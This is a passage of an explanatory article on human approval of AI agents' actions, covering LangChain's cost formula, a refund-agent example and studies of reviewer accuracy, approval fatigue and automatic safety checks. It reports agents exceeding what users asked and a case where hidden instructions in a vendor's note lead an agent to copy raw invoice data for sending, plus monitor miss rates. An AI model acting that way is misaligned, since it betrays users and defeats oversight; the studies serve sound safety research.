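The fourth reason is that an agent can't learn from its users if they never interact with it. Each edit to a draft, for example, shows the agent what the user wanted. Chase has since given an example from his own use. He rebuilt his email assistant in Agent Builder with the same starting prompt and tools, but without the memories the old one had built up from his feedback. In January 2026 he said that the new one "kind of sucks" by comparison and that he hadn't fully switched over. The comparison is fairly clean, but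 it is one person's experience with one assistant.

An agent can learn the wrong lesson from a correction, so what it learns also needs review. If a manager cuts one refund from 80 dollars to 60 because the lamp was on sale, the agent might remember that lamps are worth 60 dollars. Fleet agents ask for approval by default before they save a memory, but LangChain recommends turning this off for agents that run on a schedule so that they can save memories unattended.

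### When an agent is worth deploying

Chase turned the argument about stakes into a formula in his enterprise talk, crediting many of the ideas to Assaf Elovic, then head of AI at the software company Monday.com. He gave it in words: multiply the probability of success by the value of success, "do the opposite" for the cost of being wrong, and deploy the agent if the result exceeds the cost of running it. The conference's write-up puts this in symbols:

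p × V − (1 − p) × L > C

Here *p* is the probability that the agent gets a task right, *V* the value when it does, *L* the loss when it doesn't, and *C* the cost of a run. A developer can choose more valuable tasks, make the agent err less often, or reduce the loss from each error. To reduce errors, Chase recommends setting the order of steps in code wherever the order matters. He roughly estimates that a model told to do one step after another might comply 90% of the time, while code will do so every time.

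To limit the harm from errors, Chase recommends making actions reversible and having a person approve them. Coding agents commonly have both safeguards. An agent can submit its work as a pull request, a proposed change that a developer reviews before merging it into the main version of a program. If a bad change gets through, the developer can restore the previous version. Chase thinks this helps explain why agents succeeded early in programming. A manager can likewise review a refund before it is issued, but restoring an earlier checkpoint doesn't bring the money back.

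An example with invented numbers illustrates how much value the approval half can add. Suppose a correct refund saves the shop 4 dollars in labor, an error costs 100 dollars, each run costs 0.10 dollars, and the agent is right 95% of the time. A review costs 1 dollar, reviewers never block a correct refund, and an error they catch costs nothing further.

| Per refund, in dollars (invented) | Value of correct refunds | Loss from errors | Running and review | Result |
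|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 3.80 | 5.00 | 0.10 | −1.30 |
| Reviewers catch 80% of errors | 3.80 | 1.00 | 1.10 | +1.70 |
| Reviewers catch 20% of errors | 3.80 | 4.00 | 1.10 | −1.30 |

As Chase argues, good reviewers make an unprofitable agent profitable. Reviewers who catch only a fifth of the errors save 1 dollar per refund and cost the same amount, so the shop gains nothing from them. The agent becomes profitable once reviewers catch more than 46% of errors.

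His formula supports a more modest claim than the one about errant emails. Out of 1,000 refunds, this agent gets 50 wrong, and reviewers who catch 80% of those errors still let 10 through, so the shop can't be sure that every refund is right. It can still make money if the reviewers catch enough errors, and how many is enough depends on how much the errors cost.

Making errors reversible can help as much as having a person review the agent's actions. If the shop could recover mistaken payments, reducing the cost of an error from 100 dollars to 20, the same agent would earn 2.70 dollars per refund without a reviewer.

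### Two meanings of "reliable"

An agent can be reliable because its model rarely makes mistakes or because people catch the mistakes before they do harm. Review can make an agent reliable only in the second way. The model in the table is right 95% of the time in every row, and the results differ only because of the people checking it. With less careful reviewers, the shop's losses would rise even if the model stayed the same.

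On the same invented figures, a model that was right about 97.9% of the time would earn 1.70 per refund without review, as much as the 95% model earns with good reviewers. Above 98.75% accuracy, reviewing every refund would cost more than it saved, even if reviewers caught 80% of the errors. The shop would then do better to review only large or unusual refunds, which the approval middleware allows.

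LangChain's argument is sometimes about reducing people's fear of losses rather than the losses themselves. Chase told his audience that approval "completely changes the cost calculations in people's minds", and that review boards have an exaggerated sense of what could go wrong. He described a customer who showed a review panel the step-by-step records of an agent's runs. The panel felt less at risk, and the meeting ended early. The records may well have justified the panel's reaction, but the meeting's early end isn't evidence that they did.

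Elovic and Chase (2025), in *The Hidden Metric That Determines AI Product Success*, went further and proposed maximizing users' confidence. They calculate it by dividing a product's value by its risk times the effort of correcting its mistakes. They sensibly advise requiring approval before irreversible actions, but not for every suggestion. The metric is imprecise, however. They rate each part high, medium or low, and the same ratings, high ÷ (high × high), give "Low" for a coding tool and "Very Low" for tax software. They also assert, without data, that a product with 85% accuracy and a design that inspires confidence will beat a 95% accurate one without it on adoption and satisfaction. Even if that is true, the shop could still lose money. On the invented figures, an 85% accurate refund agent would lose 0.70 per refund even with reviewers who caught 80% of its errors.

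Reviewers' time also limits how far ambient agents can scale. Chase's case for them is that hundreds or thousands can run at once, but each one that stops for approval takes up a person's time. If the 1-dollar review is two minutes of work at 30 dollars an hour, 1,000 refunds a day take about 33 hours of reviewing. Chase acknowledged part of this problem when he said that putting a person into every small step provides no value. He prefers that the agent do a large amount of work and then present a first draft, as with a legal document or a pull request. That means fewer interruptions, but more for the reviewer to check at each one.

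## Whether human review has made agents reliable: the evidence of 2025 and 2026

LangChain has published plenty of advice on human review but little evidence that it works. Its largest body of data is a survey, *State of Agent Engineering*, which drew 1,340 responses between November 18 and December 2, 2025. Of respondents, 57.3% had agents in production, and about a third named quality as the main obstacle to putting agents into production.

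The 59.8% figure for "human review" is weak support for Chase's argument because it describes how organizations evaluate their agents, which usually means grading outputs to find out how well an agent performs. An employee who grades last week's refunds is doing human review in this sense but can't stop any of them. The sample is also lopsided, since LangChain ran the survey itself, 63% of respondents work in technology, and 49% work at companies with fewer than 100 people. Even a representative sample would only show how many teams use human review, not how many errors it catches.

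Customer accounts don't show whether human review has made agents more reliable. The most specific recent one comes from the software company Workday. Dina reports that, according to LangChain, Workday cut the time to deploy a new agent from five months to under a day, but that is a measure of speed, not reliability. There seems to be no published controlled test of LangGraph's approval features, though a small one could easily have escaped notice. The best evidence therefore comes from other products.

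### Experiments on people working with agents

Chase's claim that people's input improves results has the strongest support. Magentic-UI, an open-source agent from Microsoft Research, agrees on a plan with its user, carries it out in a web browser, and asks for help if it gets stuck. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) tested it on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants. The agent completed 30.3% of the tasks alone. When a language model played a user with extra information about each task, the agent completed 51.9%, although it asked for help in only 10% of the tasks.

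The extra information included a human-written plan for solving the task. The simulated user could comment on the agent's own plan before work began, and it supplied the final answer itself in 18% of tasks. So the result shows the value of a well-informed helper rather than an approver. A shop manager may know that the lamp was on sale, but usually won't have a written solution.

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closer to testing approval, and did so with real people. Its agent used an older LangChain design without LangGraph's approval features. In a simulation, 248 participants used the agent for six everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could check each action, and others could do both or neither. Those who checked actions could accept an action, give feedback, or specify a different one, much like the approve,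 reject and edit options in LangChain's middleware.

The agent got the right outcome 54% of the time on its own, 53% when people only checked its actions, 47% when they only edited its plans, and 56% when they did both. Some tasks showed much larger effects, in both directions. On a task involving a trip to Japan, where the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, checking its actions raised success from 6% to 23%. On an alarm-setting task that the agent already handled well, letting people edit the plan lowered success from 95% to 75%.

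People also had trouble telling good plans from bad ones. Three of the tasks started with a flawed plan, and among participants who couldn't edit it, between 79% and 97% trusted it anyway. Taking part didn't make people trust the agent significantly more, which counts a little against Chase's idea that collaboration builds trust, though one session is a short time to build it. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which current models far surpass. People would need to correct a newer agent less often, but its remaining mistakes might be harder to spot.

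*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, November 2026) tests Chase's claim about errant emails more directly. In its example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file. The agent then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The user has allowed both the tool and the recipient, and the file name looks ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals the problem.

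The experiment had 80 volunteers, each of whom made 12 decisions. Half of the requests broke the user's rules. Four groups of 20 saw different approval screens:

| Approval screen | Bad requests approved | Harmless requests refused | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 8.3% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact arguments added | 43.3% | 10.0% | 23.4 seconds |
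| User's instructions and full log added | 32.5% | 12.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Same facts, with a summary of the consequences | 24.2% | 14.2% | 33.2 seconds |

Better screens seem to make a real difference, but even with the best one, people approved almost a quarter of the bad requests. Reviewers with the plain screen caught 45% of bad requests, just short of the 46% that the invented refund shop needed to break even. That example also assumed that reviewers never refused a correct refund, which seems optimistic given the third column.

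The groups were small, the volunteers were unpaid, and Hossain and colleagues had not registered their analysis in advance. They are also unsure whether the summary works better than the log. After adjustment, the summary reduced bad approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether an interface makes them more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes an interface that spelled out a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

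### Approval fatigue

People who answer many approval requests tend to stop reading them closely, a problem known as approval fatigue. The usual evidence is a high approval rate. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. By August 2026 the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

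A high approval rate doesn't by itself show carelessness. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 970 are harmless. A perfect reviewer approves 97% of them, but so does a reviewer who rejects 30 at random and catches, on average, about one of the harmful ones. Claude Code's users are less accepting of the plans it presents, rejecting 39% of them, although a person can reject a plan as a matter of taste.

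To measure how much attention people pay to prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

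Fatigue would produce that decline, but so could differences between testers. People who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner than people who read, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the timing of the planted prompt at random. The testers were also working in a test environment, where a mistake would do less harm than in their own code. And Anthropic published the study to explain why it was replacing manual approval in its own product. These are good reasons to doubt the exact figure, but it would have to be very far off for manual approval to look safe.

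This result probably differs from that of Hossain and colleagues partly because bad requests came up at different rates. Their volunteers faced a bad request half the time, while Anthropic's testers faced one in a whole session. People presumably look harder when they have reason to expect a problem. If so, they will tend to review agents less carefully as the agents improve, since a manager who has approved 200 correct refunds in a row has little reason to read the next one closely. The two studies differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

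Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) similarly found that developers who watch and interrupt their coding agents review approval requests less closely.

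Watching an agent as it works is better suited to code than to `pay_refund`, because the money may already have been sent by the time the manager interrupts. More interruptions also don't necessarily mean that users catch more errors.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems involving agents and files, and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, often to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt didn't make the effects clear. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine but can run anything the script contains.

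Nearly all of these findings come from coding, and Anthropic warns that its own findings may not apply to other fields or products. An 80-dollar refund is easier to understand than a shell command, which should help the manager, but the manager may see the same kind of request all day.

### Asking less often and showing more

One remedy is to require approval only for actions that matter. Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, suggests sorting actions by how bad a mistake would be. Under this scheme, reading data and drafting emails need no approval, updating a support ticket needs it only in unusual cases, and payments and deletions always need it. Users expressed similar preferences in a 12-person study by Mozannar and colleagues. Several wanted to approve payments, but half thought it unnecessary to approve adding an item to a shopping cart.

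Such a rule could remove most prompts. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its programming interface appear irreversible, though it relied on a model to classify them, and nearly half of the actions were in software engineering. The rule would remove fewer prompts for a refund agent, whose whole job is sending payments and emails to customers. The shop would have to set an approval threshold by amount, which LangChain's conditions on tool approval allow.

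However, fewer prompts don't guarantee better decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without software backgrounds as they supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved every action, another relied on automatic review by a model, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

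The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but they blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the overreach than approving every action did. By Yan's counts, about 60% of the overreach got through under the rules, compared with about 40% when people approved every action. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and of the 148 unwanted actions that went through, they had approved 133 when asked. Yan compared whole designs, so the study doesn't show why people approved more when prompted less. But it does show a weakness in any setting like Fleet's Ask, which postpones the decision to a moment when the user may be less careful.

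Another remedy is to give the reviewer better information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that a bare "Allow this action?" leaves people essentially guessing, and that most approval prompts in working products show just a raw command on one line. Holloran warns against relying on the agent's own explanation, because the model that wrote it also chose the action. He would have ordinary code look up the order and display something like "Refund $940.00 of $94.00", which a reviewer can immediately see is wrong. The experiment by Hossain and colleagues supports showing exact arguments, but arguments alone can't expose a problem like the one with the auditor's file, which began in an earlier step.

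LangGraph developers can build any of these screens, since they decide what `interrupt()` sends to the reviewer. The summary of consequences takes the most work, because it requires a separate record of where each file or figure came from.

Automatic checks are the most ambitious remedy. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model reviews actions that simpler rules haven't cleared. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

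Anthropic found that this check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands its testers saw. The software developer Simon Willison agrees that it is better than constant prompting, but points out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that the other 11% would still go through. The check did somewhat worse in an earlier test on real cases. Anthropic reported that it missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude Code had overstepped what the company's employees wanted. In most of these misses, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. It blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions.

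Automatic review doesn't always beat people, either. In Yan's experiment, it blocked about 6 percentage points less overreach than people who approved every action, though the estimates are too imprecise to show which works better. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. A sensible refund agent would probably combine a fixed limit on amounts, an automatic check for anything unusual, and a manager who sees only the few remaining cases, with the order total beside the proposed refund.

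### LangChain's position in November 2026

LangChain's money is going mostly into other forms of oversight. Dina reports that the company will put the 300 million dollars it raised that month into LangSmith, its paid platform for running, testing and governing agents, which it says more than 7,000 organizations use. The investment more than doubled LangChain's valuation from 1.25 billion dollars a year earlier. It has 435 full-time employees and plans to have 850 by the end of 2027.

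*AI agent tooling provider LangChain secures $300M investment* (Deutscher, 2026) describes how LangSmith records a trace, a log of every step in an agent's run, then looks for faults, ranks them by severity and generates code to fix them. Developers can also restore an earlier version of an agent if an update breaks it. This is mostly review after the agent has acted, so it could reveal that the refund agent overpays for lamps, but only after some customers had received the money. Deutscher mentions human approval in one line, as an optional part of LangGraph.

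The change in what LangChain sells doesn't show that Chase has given up on human approval, and neither do his own statements from 2026. When asked about the funding, he said that "the agent's behavior is the hard part to control", which is compatible with almost any view of human review. In his January interview with Sequoia Capital, he was more specific, saying he still wanted agents to produce first drafts for people to review because the agents weren't yet reliable enough to work unchecked.

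Chase did describe some roles for people other than approving an agent's actions. At the payments company Klarna, by his account, an agent that can't resolve a customer's problem hands it to an employee, with a report that another agent has prepared. In the refund shop, the employee would decide the amount using the agent's research, instead of approving a figure the agent had chosen. He also described people grading a sample of past runs so that a model can learn to grade the rest by the same standards.

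For now, he said, a self-improving agent can propose a change to its instructions and a person reviews it, which "keeps it on the rails". He also wants to add a process that reads each day's traces overnight and updates the instructions itself, but he regards how to make that safe and acceptable to users as an open question.

Chase thinks people may correct agents less in the future if the agents get good enough. He made this prediction seven months before Anthropic published its test of reviewers. In these statements, he hasn't argued that human approval should be reduced because people are bad at it.
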